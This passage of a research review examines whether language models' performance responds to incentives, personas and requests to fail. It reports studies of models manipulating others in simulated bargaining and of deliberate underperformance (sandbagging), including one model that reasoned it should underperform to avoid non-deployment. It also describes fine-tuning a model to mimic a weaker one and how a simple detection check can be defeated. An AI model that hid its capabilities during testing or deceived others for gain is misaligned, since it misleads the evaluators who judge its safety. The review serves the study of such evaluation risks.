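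Each model chose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. Most outcomes were numbers of lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species, and the rest were political policies. The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcome $i$ has average value $u_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, the chance that the model picks it over outcome $j$ is

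$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes of equal value give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread in the denominator gives 84%.

The rankings were coherent and, on average, correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of animals put saving 60 humans first and saving one jellyfish last.

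The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

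Offering models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their performance. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie, and the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. A larger gap in preference between outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Scores on tasks with right answers showed no benefit either. On a coding benchmark, the models solved 57.7% of problems with a preferred outcome, 59.5% with an unpreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

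Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Unpreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

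The exhortation stressed that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well. Both versions of the prompt offered the same reward, funding for treatment at a children's hospital, so they differed only in the exhortation. Adding it improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. The win rate was 84% for essays, 81% for abstracts and for failure reports, and 62% for translations. The models clearly had room to improve, and the judges could detect the improvement.

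The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so they did not simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging. It could also be a milder form of refusal, since post-training teaches models to avoid helping with harmful projects. The models' own preferences among outcomes, by contrast, did not affect the quality of their entries.

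These preferences may reflect only judgments about which outcome is better. A model can judge that saving 1,000 people is better than saving one without that judgment affecting how well it writes an essay. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model in other situations, though they did not test the most capable models.

### Motivating and demotivating prefixes

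Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested older models on a wider range of incentives. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models 1,305 tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday. Ten different prefixes went before each task. Eight should have motivated a person, for instance by promising 1,000 dollars or threatening punishment. The other two called the task meaningless or said that there was no point in trying hard. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. In a separate session, the models rated their own motivation out of 100. The averages across the five models were:

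| Prefix | Motivation reported before the task | Quality of the answer | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Purpose | 85 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 84 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Promise of money | 82 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Threatened loss of money | 91 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Legacy | 79 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Threat of punishment | 87 | 4.87 | 411 |
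| The task is futile | 68 | 5.16 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 56 | 5.00 | 381 |

Both demotivating prefixes lowered quality in all five models. Average quality was also lower with every motivating prefix than with no prefix, though only the drop for competition was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 40 combinations of a model and a motivating prefix, one showed a significant gain in quality (Gemini with the competition prefix, from 5.46 to 5.53).

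The threat of punishment produced the lowest average score, mainly because it cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.28 to 3.75. Without that model, calling the task meaningless would have produced the lowest average score.

Nahum and colleagues also write that a threatened loss raised performance and effort more than a promised gain in every model except Llama, much as people tend to care more about losses than about equal gains. Their figures support this for the effort rating. For overall quality, the threatened loss did better than the promised gain in only three of the five models, and neither prefix beat having no prefix in any of them, so at most the threatened loss did less harm.

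The researchers did not test a neutral prefix, so part of the decline may come from putting any unrelated sentence before the task. They also cut answers off at 1,000 tokens. Gemini's average answer grew from 761 tokens to 830 with the promise of money and 845 with the threatened loss, so more of its answers probably hit the limit.

#### Reported motivation and choice

Models' reported motivation rose with all eight motivating prefixes, even though quality mostly fell. The threat of punishment raised reported motivation from 75 to 87 but lowered quality more than any other prefix.

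Nahum and colleagues still found that reported motivation and quality were correlated across tasks, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. This may mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which included counting to a billion and physical actions that a language model can't perform. A model could report low motivation for such a task and also do it badly, without the low motivation causing the poor performance.

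Incentives did affect which task a model chose. When the researchers offered two tasks and promised money for one, the models picked that one 81% of the time. They picked a task described as futile only 12.5% of the time. As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the factors that influenced a model's choices did not improve its performance.

The two studies seem to disagree about encouragement, which slightly lowered quality in one, while exhortation greatly improved it in the other. The exhortation study put a task-specific message at the end of the prompt, while the other study started the prompt with the same prefixes for every task. The exhortation study also used newer models, and its judges compared two answers directly instead of grading each one separately. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

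### Incentives that change the best choice

An incentive has a clearer effect when it changes which action benefits the model most. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) studied this by testing six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in six simulated settings where a model could gain by misleading others.

In the bargaining setting, two agents share 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says it values them. If agent $i$ states a value of $s_i$ and agent $j$ a value of $s_j$, then agent $i$ receives

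$$100 \times \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Suppose both truly value the tokens at 10. If both are honest, each gets 50. If one claims 90, it gets 90. The researchers then added a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating one's value. A penalty of 250 is more than the whole pot, so no one can gain by lying. At that level, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B lied about as often as before.

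In four of the other settings, the prompt only restated or emphasised a goal that the model already had. The email-sorting prompt, for example, described the metric the company would use to judge the model. The researchers measured how steeply manipulation changed as the incentive grew. The average slope was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in a committee setting where the incentive was also part of the payoffs. The slope was between 0.010 and 0.079 in the four settings with verbal incentives. The researchers conclude that stating an incentive does little unless it is built into the structure of the task.

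This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Zaman and colleagues warn that slopes from different settings are not directly comparable, and no setting had both kinds of incentive. Averaging also obscures some strong reactions, such as slopes of 0.203 for Gemini and 0.187 for Grok 4 in the email task, both above the average for the committee. The study measures willingness to manipulate, which may respond to incentives differently from skill.

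It does suggest why promised tips have so little effect on test scores. Even in the bargaining setting, the penalty exists only as part of a simulated game, and the model never receives or loses anything. But the penalty makes honesty the better move, while a tip for a correct answer leaves the same answer correct. It could only help by making extra work worthwhile. If a model weighed effort in this way, it would choose the amount of effort $e$ that maximises

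$$R \times s(e) - c(e)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s(e)$ is the chance of a right answer with that much effort and $c(e)$ is the cost of the effort. If effort costs nothing, the best choice is the same for a reward of 1 dollar or 1,000. If it has a cost, perhaps because training favoured short answers, then a larger reward should lead to more work and better scores. The tip experiments on ChatGPT showed no such pattern, and the preferred outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's study didn't produce one either.

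### Do judges just reward length?

The models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote more when exhorted. Essays grew by about 17 words, grant abstracts by 14 and failure reports by 66. Longer entries also tended to win, perhaps because the judges were biased towards length or because those entries covered more and so were better.

Longer entries also won more often when the researchers compared preferred with unpreferred outcomes, although the two sets of entries differed very little in average length. The judges therefore favoured longer entries even without an exhortation, but this doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

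Length can't easily explain the whole effect. Another model compared the entries on specific qualities without being told which came from the exhortation. After the researchers adjusted for length, essays written with the exhortation still had deeper arguments, and failure reports written with it proposed more concrete actions. Translations leave little room for extra material, but the version written with the exhortation still won 62% of the time. This was the weakest effect of the four tasks, which suggests that room to add material accounts for part of the gain on the other three.

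In Nahum and colleagues' study, threatening a loss of money made answers about 5% longer on average but lowered their quality. With each money prefix, GPT-4o gave Gemini's answers higher marks for effort but lower marks overall. Unfinished answers may have contributed to this, but GPT-4o's grades clearly didn't depend on length alone.

### Skill, effort or a different reading of the request

Exhortations have mostly not raised scores on questions with right answers. They add no knowledge, but scores should rise if they make a model's existing knowledge easier to use. The average EmotionPrompt phrase had little effect without examples, the emotional sentences had almost none on maths, and in Ahmed and colleagues' test the difference between praising caution and praising confidence was within chance. Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation was the most effective prompt in these studies, but they report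 results for it only on writing tasks, so there is no comparable test of its effect on accuracy.

Extra effort is a more plausible explanation. In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building test, adding an encouraging line to the prompt led a model to use more of its existing skill. Similar gains should appear when extra work improves the result and the model would otherwise stop too early.

Encouragement and stated stakes have less scope to change effort on many reasoning tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) varied the built-in effort setting of two GPT-OSS models between low, medium and high. The length of the reasoning barely changed on arithmetic. It changed somewhat more on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but accuracy stayed about the same. Problem difficulty had a larger effect on length. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder type of arithmetic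 problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Hu and Wang infer that training largely fixes how much a model reasons about each problem, and that the setting only caps it. A sentence about someone's career is unlikely to have a much larger effect on these tasks than a setting designed to change effort.

The third possibility is that an exhortation changes how the model interprets the request. A plain request for an essay doesn't specify how ambitious the essay should be, so a short, competent one is a reasonable response. Stressing the importance of the competition suggests that the user wants something more impressive. Essays written after an exhortation contained about 10 more rare words per 1,000, which a change of style explains at least as well as greater effort does. The same reinterpretation could also explain the effect of the demotivating prefixes. Telling a model that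 there is no point in trying hard is close to asking for less, and answers to tasks described as meaningless were 30% shorter.

This would explain why exhortation affects writing so much more than test scores. An essay can be better or worse in many ways, and the prompt helps determine which ones matter, whereas the right answer to a chemistry question is the same no matter how important the question is. Under the shared-skill account, exhortation could work by increasing effort or by setting a more demanding goal, neither of which requires a change in skill.

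The simulated-writer account can also explain some of the results. A world-class essayist should write better than a skilled one, and a threatened writer may do worse out of fear. But a character with ordinary human motives should also try harder when an essay could save 1,000 lives, and the models showed no sign of doing so. The surface-cue account fits the small, inconsistent effects of emotional sentences, but it doesn't explain why entries were worse for harmful outcomes but no different between preferred and unpreferred ones.

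To test whether an exhortation increases a model's effort or changes how it interprets the request, researchers could give the model a detailed marking scheme and a fixed word count, with and without the exhortation. If the exhortation mainly clarifies the request, its advantage should shrink, because the marking scheme already supplies that information. If it increases effort, the advantage should remain, and the model's reasoning should show more planning or revision before the final text.

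## Experiments that ask a model to score lower

Some experiments ask a model to fail a test. If the model can use its knowledge equally well for any goal, it should be able to choose wrong answers and score far below random guessing.

Neuropsychologists have long looked for scores below chance to detect people who fake memory loss and other impairments. Suppose a patient answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 30 right. Someone with no memory of the material would get about 50, with a standard error of 5. A score of 30 is four standard errors below that, so the patient has almost certainly recognised right answers and avoided them. Cacioli (2026) applied this reasoning to language models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. Cacioli notes that few people who fake score below chance, so a score at or above chance doesn't show that someone is honest.

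The guessing level needs some care with language models, because they often favour one letter. A model that always answers D scores whatever share of the right answers happen to be D. Let $p_c$ be the share of questions whose right answer is letter $c$, and $q_c$ the share of the model's answers that are $c$. If the letters it picks have nothing to do with the right answers, its expected score is

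$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c$$

which cannot be lower than the smallest $p_c$. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, call this minimum the answer-key floor.

Deliberately choosing a wrong answer takes less knowledge than choosing the right one. If a model can rule out one of four options on every question but can't choose between the other three, it scores 33% on average when it aims to be right and 0% when it aims to be wrong.

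### Asking for a particular score

Gan and colleagues asked whether a strong model could pass for a weaker one, using a smaller model from the same family as the reference. To pass, the strong model had to reach the requested score, lose accuracy on the questions the smaller model finds hard, and make the same kinds of mistakes as the smaller model.

To measure difficulty, they collected 1,985 tasks in maths, coding, multiple-choice reasoning and the use of software tools. Six open models attempted every task at two temperature settings, which gave twelve sets of answers. The researchers then fitted a standard model of test-taking, in which the chance that test-taker $m$ solves task $i$ is

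$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Because twelve sets of answers are few for this method, Gan and colleagues used the difficulties only to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard.

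They first tried prompting. The prompt told a model to answer about 80% of the questions correctly, or 60%, and so on down, and called this a hard requirement. These are the scores on the four-option reasoning questions:

| Requested score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% |
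| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | – |
| 20% | 1.2% | – | – |

The scores of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, barely changed. Claude and Gemini stayed near their normal scores until the requested score dropped below half, and then scored much lower than requested.

Claude and Gemini each answered 250 questions, so 1.2% is 3 right answers, compared with 62.5 expected from guessing. The distance below the guessing level, in standard errors, is

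$$\frac{0.25 - 0.012}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 250}} \approx \frac{0.238}{0.027} \approx 8.7$$

A model guessing at random would do this badly less than once in 10<sup>26</sup> tests. The score is still more than 8 standard errors below the answer-key floor, which was 23.7% on these questions. Claude's 22.4%, however, is only one standard error below 25%, so the score alone doesn't show whether Claude guessed or chose which questions to get right.

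Gan and colleagues conclude that prompting can't produce a requested score, but their test made this very hard. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see how many it had already got right, and the prompt told it to decide question by question. To score 60%, it would have had to fail at random on four questions in ten. A model that always chose the more likely of the two outcomes, passing or failing, would get everything right when the requested score was above 50% and everything wrong when it was below, which is close to what Claude and Gemini did. A fairer test would put a random number from 1 to 100 in each prompt and tell the model to answer wrongly whenever the number was above 60.

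### Larger models avoid the answer, smaller ones often don't

A model's size makes a large difference to whether it can fail on request. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five Qwen3.5 models the same questions twice, asking once for the right option and once for a wrong one. They worded each request in three ways and averaged the results. These are the shares of right answers on two of their four-option tests:

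| Model size (parameters) | Science, asked to be right | Science, asked to be wrong | Reading, asked to be right | Reading, asked to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0% | 56.3% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| 2 billion | 80.3% | 76.6% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| 4 billion | 91.7% | 34.7% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| 9 billion | 94.5% | 20.0% | 92.8% | 24.6% |
| 27 billion | 97.5% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 4.3% |

When asked to be wrong, the two smallest models mostly kept choosing the right option. The largest got about 9 of 1,165 science questions right, while guessing would have given about 291. Farajidizaji and Raina read each choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters, with the model's reasoning mode switched off, so the largest model avoided the right options without writing anything out first.

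The 9-billion-parameter model's results are harder to interpret because Farajidizaji and Raina count any wrong option as following the request, and a model that ignored the questions and always picked the same letter would also score around 25%. The 9-billion-parameter model's science score also varied widely with the wording of the request (standard deviation of 15 points).

Cacioli found that one small model did default to certain answer letters. The first experiment used 2,000 difficult questions in four subjects, each with ten options, so guessing would score 10%. A system prompt told Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to underperform, as if they were much weaker models. Cacioli had predicted that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below chance. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

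When asked to fail, Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama's answers changed much more, but they shifted towards the middle of the list of answer options, with 32% at E and 26% at F. On physics questions where E was right, asking Llama to fail raised its accuracy by 33 points.

To check whether the wrong options at E and F were just unusually tempting, Cacioli rotated the options of the same 2,000 questions so that each moved to a new letter (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026). Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% in the new one. After the rotation, it was right 72.1% of the time when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

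But the letters don't fully explain Llama's answers. If Llama had ignored the options' content, it would have scored about 50% when the right answer was at E and roughly 10% overall. It scored 21.7% overall with the options in their original order, so it still favored the right answer rather than avoiding it. Cacioli's preplanned test was also ambiguous. After rotation, Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of the questions, below Cacioli's 50% threshold for a fixed position preference, and followed the same option to its new letter on 19.7%.

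In the first experiment, two of the three models scored much lower when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct than when it told them to underperform. With the more exact request, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12.0%, depending on the subject, and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%. Both could avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't get them to do it. Llama scored between 10.8% and 34.3%, so it never fell below chance.

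More detailed instructions don't always help. In a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli tested six requests to score lower, using two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. One request told the model to identify the most likely correct answer and then choose something else. Given this request, Llama-3-8B picked the letter I for 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 87.4%. Both models also always picked I when the prompt gave only the answer format and no question. With the other five requests, they still did better on questions they normally got right, so their answers depended on the questions even though they favoured certain letters.

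The largest Qwen3.5 model did not show this problem. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's three wordings was almost the same two-step request, and the model averaged 0.8% on science across the three, so it cannot have scored above 2.4% with any of them. Their questions were easier than Cacioli's and had fewer options, so the comparison is rough. Still, Cacioli's results seem to reflect a limit of small models rather than a general rule about how models perform when asked to fail.

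### How much knowledge the failures used

Under the shared-skill account, a model that is asked to fail avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the rest. With a normal accuracy of $a$ and $m$ options, this gives

$$\text{score when failing} = \frac{1-a}{m-1}$$

The table compares this prediction with some of the measured scores. In the two-option test, the model had to label a short text as positive or negative. When asked to fail, it had to give the opposite label.

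| Model and test | Options | Normal score | Predicted score when failing | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | 4 | 96.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 4 | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, science | 4 | 97.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reading | 4 | 95.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, positive or negative | 2 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, economics, least likely option | 10 | 54.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
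| Llama-3-8B, economics, least likely option | 10 | 49.2% | 5.6% | 24.7% |

The larger models scored close to the predicted values, using almost everything they knew to answer wrongly. Claude and Gemini did so even though the prompt had asked for scores of 20% and 30%. Qwen-2.5-7B scored lower than predicted, probably because a model that has only a weak guess at the right answer can still avoid it by choosing the least likely of the ten options.

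These results favour the shared-skill account more strongly than any result from the persona or incentive studies does. The surface-cue account can't explain 3 right answers out of 250, although it fits Llama's drift towards E. The simulated-writer account can explain the results only if the simulated character is wrong on purpose.

The evidence is weaker than the close fit suggests, because finding a wrong option is much easier than finding the right one. A model could lose much of its skill when asked to fail and still get nearly every question wrong. A stricter test would require an output that the model could produce only by fully solving the problem. Farajidizaji and Raina came close to this by asking for twice the right answer to arithmetic problems. But they checked only whether the model returned the original answer, so a miscalculated number counted as following the request. On one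 set of 180 problems, the largest model returned the original answer for about 18% of those it could solve.

### Following an instruction or having a goal

Developers and regulators use tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a model that hid its skills during testing would be a serious problem. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to treating wrong answers as evidence of such a strategy when a researcher asked for them. The model may have given them simply because "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible".

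Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers had cued the signs they later took for spontaneous language. To avoid a similar mistake with AI, Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a system's capability from its propensity, meaning its tendency to attempt something.

Claude scored 1.2% after a prompt that demanded a low score, so the result doesn't show whether it would tend to score low without one. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a score below the answer-key floor is not proof of intent. These limits don't affect the conclusion about skill, because the experiment works only if the model follows the instruction. People who rely on test scores still have reason to worry, because a developer who wanted a model to look harmless could put the same instruction in a system prompt.

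A model with a goal of failing would fail even when nobody had asked it to, and it would change its method when its current one stopped lowering its score. For instance, researchers could tell a model to choose wrong options and later mention that an error in the answer key is giving marks for wrong options. A model trying to score low would switch to the right options, while one that was only following the instruction would keep choosing wrong ones.

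Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. No one had told it to answer wrongly, so it had worked out for itself that failing would serve its goal. But the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would pursue such a goal without being given one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether the same behaviour appears when the conflict is harmless, such as when a model must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better.

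A model's stated plans also don't reliably predict what it does. Chaudhary found in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (2026) that models sometimes say they intend to fail and still submit correct code or answers.

Training a model to give wrong answers can have much wider effects than asking for them. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that ranged from slightly wrong to nonsensical. With maths answers, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers got worse. The trained model wrote false answers when it answered freely, but it still gave the true answer a higher probability when shown a list of options, so it had kept its knowledge, as in the prompted failures. The persona selection model would predict something like this, since a writer who keeps asserting known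 falsehoods is probably dishonest in other ways. A lasting tendency to fail would be more likely to come from training than from a single prompt.

### Failing like a weaker model

A score of 1.2% gives itself away. Someone hiding a capability would want a believable score with believable mistakes.

Gan and colleagues tried to produce one by training. They first used reinforcement learning to reward a model for landing near a requested accuracy, but three attempts moved the score by less than 2 points. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers written by the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The training left the original weights $W$ alone and learned a small correction $BA$ to add to them, which the researchers could scale up or down:

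$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha BA$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and larger values weaken it. The researchers used half of the questions to find the value of $\alpha$ for each target score and the other half to test it. When they aimed for 80% and 60% of the model's normal accuracy on the reasoning questions, they missed by only 1.9 points on average.

The weakened model met the first criterion but not the other two. At about the same overall accuracy as the smaller model, it got more of the hard questions right (41% against 15%) but fewer of the easy ones. It also answered D 46% of the time at that setting, and 74% of the time when its accuracy was down to 50%. At the most extreme setting, D accounted for up to 97% of its new errors. None of the ordinary models in the study gave any letter more than 30% of the time.

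The model hadn't copied this habit from its teacher, whose answers were spread fairly evenly. The way the model picks a letter explains the habit better. It gives each letter a score, called a logit, and picks the letter with the highest one. At a moderate setting, the training had raised D's logit by 1.14 on average, which multiplies the odds of D by about three. This was enough to change the answer to D when another letter had scored only slightly higher, but not when another letter had scored much higher. Gan and colleagues suggest that raising one letter's logit was the easiest way for a small correction to lower the accuracy. Learning which questions a weaker model would miss, and how it would miss them, would take a far more detailed change.

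Two further tests support this. The researchers measured the average shift in the logits on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, compared with 89.4% before any weakening, and the share of D answers dropped from 70% to 13%. The model had therefore kept much of its knowledge, but a bias towards one letter hid it. When the researchers instead shuffled the answer options, a weakened model still chose D two-thirds of the time. The same training made two Llama models favour A, so the favoured letter depends on the model.

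The results were different on software-tool tasks, where the model had to write out the tool's name and the details of the request and so had no answer letter to favour. The weakened model's scores missed the researchers' targets by 7 points, but its mistakes closely resembled those of the smaller model. A repeat with a Llama model was inconclusive because its teacher could barely use the tools.

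Human inspection didn't reveal the letter bias. Two people sorted 740 written answers by type of error, such as a miscalculation or a misunderstood question. On the reasoning questions, the weakened model and the smaller one had almost identical proportions of each type, but counting letters immediately distinguished them. Gan and colleagues warn that this check is easy to defeat, since anyone who knows about the bias can remove it and keep much of the drop in score.

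When the prompt told GPT-5.6 to play a beginner student who often gets things wrong, it scored 32%, and its answers were spread evenly across all four letters, with no obvious bias toward one. It scored 97.6% when told to imitate a much weaker language model. The beginner prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score only from 90.2% to 83.5%. GPT-5.6's 32% is not far above guessing, so its answers may have been nearly random, or they may have followed misconceptions that real beginners have. The even spread of letters fits both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires comparing the model's mistakes with those of actual learners, as studies of simulated learners do.

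## Studies of models playing people who know less

If a persona set a model's level of skill, a model playing a novice would keep making a novice's mistakes even when a teacher rephrased the question. Competence leakage, in which the model shows knowledge the novice should lack, would be evidence against the idea that personas set skill.

A leak, in which the model shows knowledge its character lacks, is more informative than a mistake. If a simulated pupil who has never learned to borrow in subtraction does it correctly, the model clearly still had the method. If the pupil keeps getting it wrong, the model may be unable to use the method while playing the role, or it may be giving wrong answers on purpose, as larger models can when prompted to score low.

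The simplest check is whether a simulated pupil scores like a real one. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, told 11 models to answer as an average American pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12. They used 489 questions from a national school test and converted each model's score into a percentile among real pupils, so a perfect simulation would score at the 50th percentile. In maths, OpenAI's o3-mini stayed above the 98th percentile in all three grades. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th in grade 4 reading, close to the result of random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo was near the average in grade 4 maths, at the 45th percentile, but only at the 12th in grade 8. No combination of model and prompt matched average pupils in every grade and subject.

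The persona clearly lowered some scores. But a model could also score low by guessing at random, so its specific mistakes are better evidence than its total score of whether it is simulating a nine-year-old.

### One pupil's subtraction mistake

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils built for teachers to practise on. One of them, Raphael, is a third-grader who has never learned to borrow. In every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one. For 325 − 74, this gives:

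| Column | Correct method | Raphael's method |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Tens | 12 − 7 = 5, after borrowing from the hundreds | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Hundreds | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Answer | 251 | 351 |

A teacher asked Raphael, a student played by the model, how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325. Raphael should have said 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295, which requires borrowing.

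Raphael can apply his rule without knowing how to borrow, but anyone working out that rule from his answer of 351 has to know that the answer should be 251 and that the tens column needs borrowing. The correct method also shows which problems will expose his mistake. He gets 378 − 74 right, for example, because no column needs borrowing. His profile adds that he has memorised subtraction up to 20, so he also gets 18 − 9 right, although his column rule would give 11. To predict his answers and say which will be wrong, a model needs both his rule and the correct method.

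Predicting a pupil's mistakes is also harder for models than solving the problems. According to *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), one model solved 92.4% of a set of maths questions but produced the specific wrong answer of a simulated pupil only 66.3% of the time. For another model, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a case where Claude Sonnet 4, playing a seventh-grader, had to explain how a pupil got 4 when the correct answer was 10. The model first reached 10, then added a step to force the answer to 4.

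### Leaks during simulated lessons

Xu and colleagues examined 130 transcripts of teachers talking to simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil replies. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew, what it misunderstood and how it reasoned. Pupils showing knowledge beyond their profile accounted for 36.5% of profile violations in a first-grade addition lesson, 66.9% in a subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a fifth-grade science lesson about identifying a mystery substance. In another 8% to 12% of violations, a pupil noticed its own misconception, or learned from the teacher when, according to its profile, it shouldn't have.

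These figures don't show how often simulated pupils leak, because the researchers chose only transcripts that contained at least one violation. Even in those transcripts, the pupils committed about one violation for every seven replies, or 488 in total. Some violations were the opposite of leaks, such as when Raphael said he didn't know the answer to 120 − 70 instead of applying his rule and getting 150. In the addition lesson, excess knowledge and excess self-awareness together made up less than half of the violations.

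The researchers then tested whether the same questions would cause leaks again. They took cases where GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and put the teacher's question to five model configurations, three times each, with different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-5.3-chat violated the profile again at these rates:

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
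| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a turn-by-turn replay of the conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a conversation in which it wrote the pupil's replies afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The rates are high partly because the model had already failed on these questions once. The samples also seem small, since the percentages are consistent with only about 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases. Other language models did most of the judging, and human judgments matched theirs on 81% of the roughly 200 replies checked.

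Xu and colleagues suggest that conversations cause more leaks because the model must maintain a misconception while responding to the teacher. Earlier leaks may also lead to later ones. The subtraction transcripts averaged about five violations each, so a replayed conversation may already have shown Raphael borrowing correctly. On the simulated-writer account, the model would then go on to play a more able pupil. This might explain why subtraction leaks were less common when the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

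Stronger models generally leaked less, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found the opposite pattern for model strength. They told seven open models to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer, and then gave the pupil feedback. It addressed the pupil's actual misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. Let $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ be how often the pupil switched to the right answer after each kind of feedback, in that order. The selective flip score is

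$$\mathrm{SFS} = F_T - \frac{F_M + F_G}{2}$$

A pupil who learns only from relevant feedback would score close to 1. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, which gave it a score of about 0.02. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.09. Do and colleagues conclude that models treat any correction as a signal to re-solve the problem with their own knowledge.

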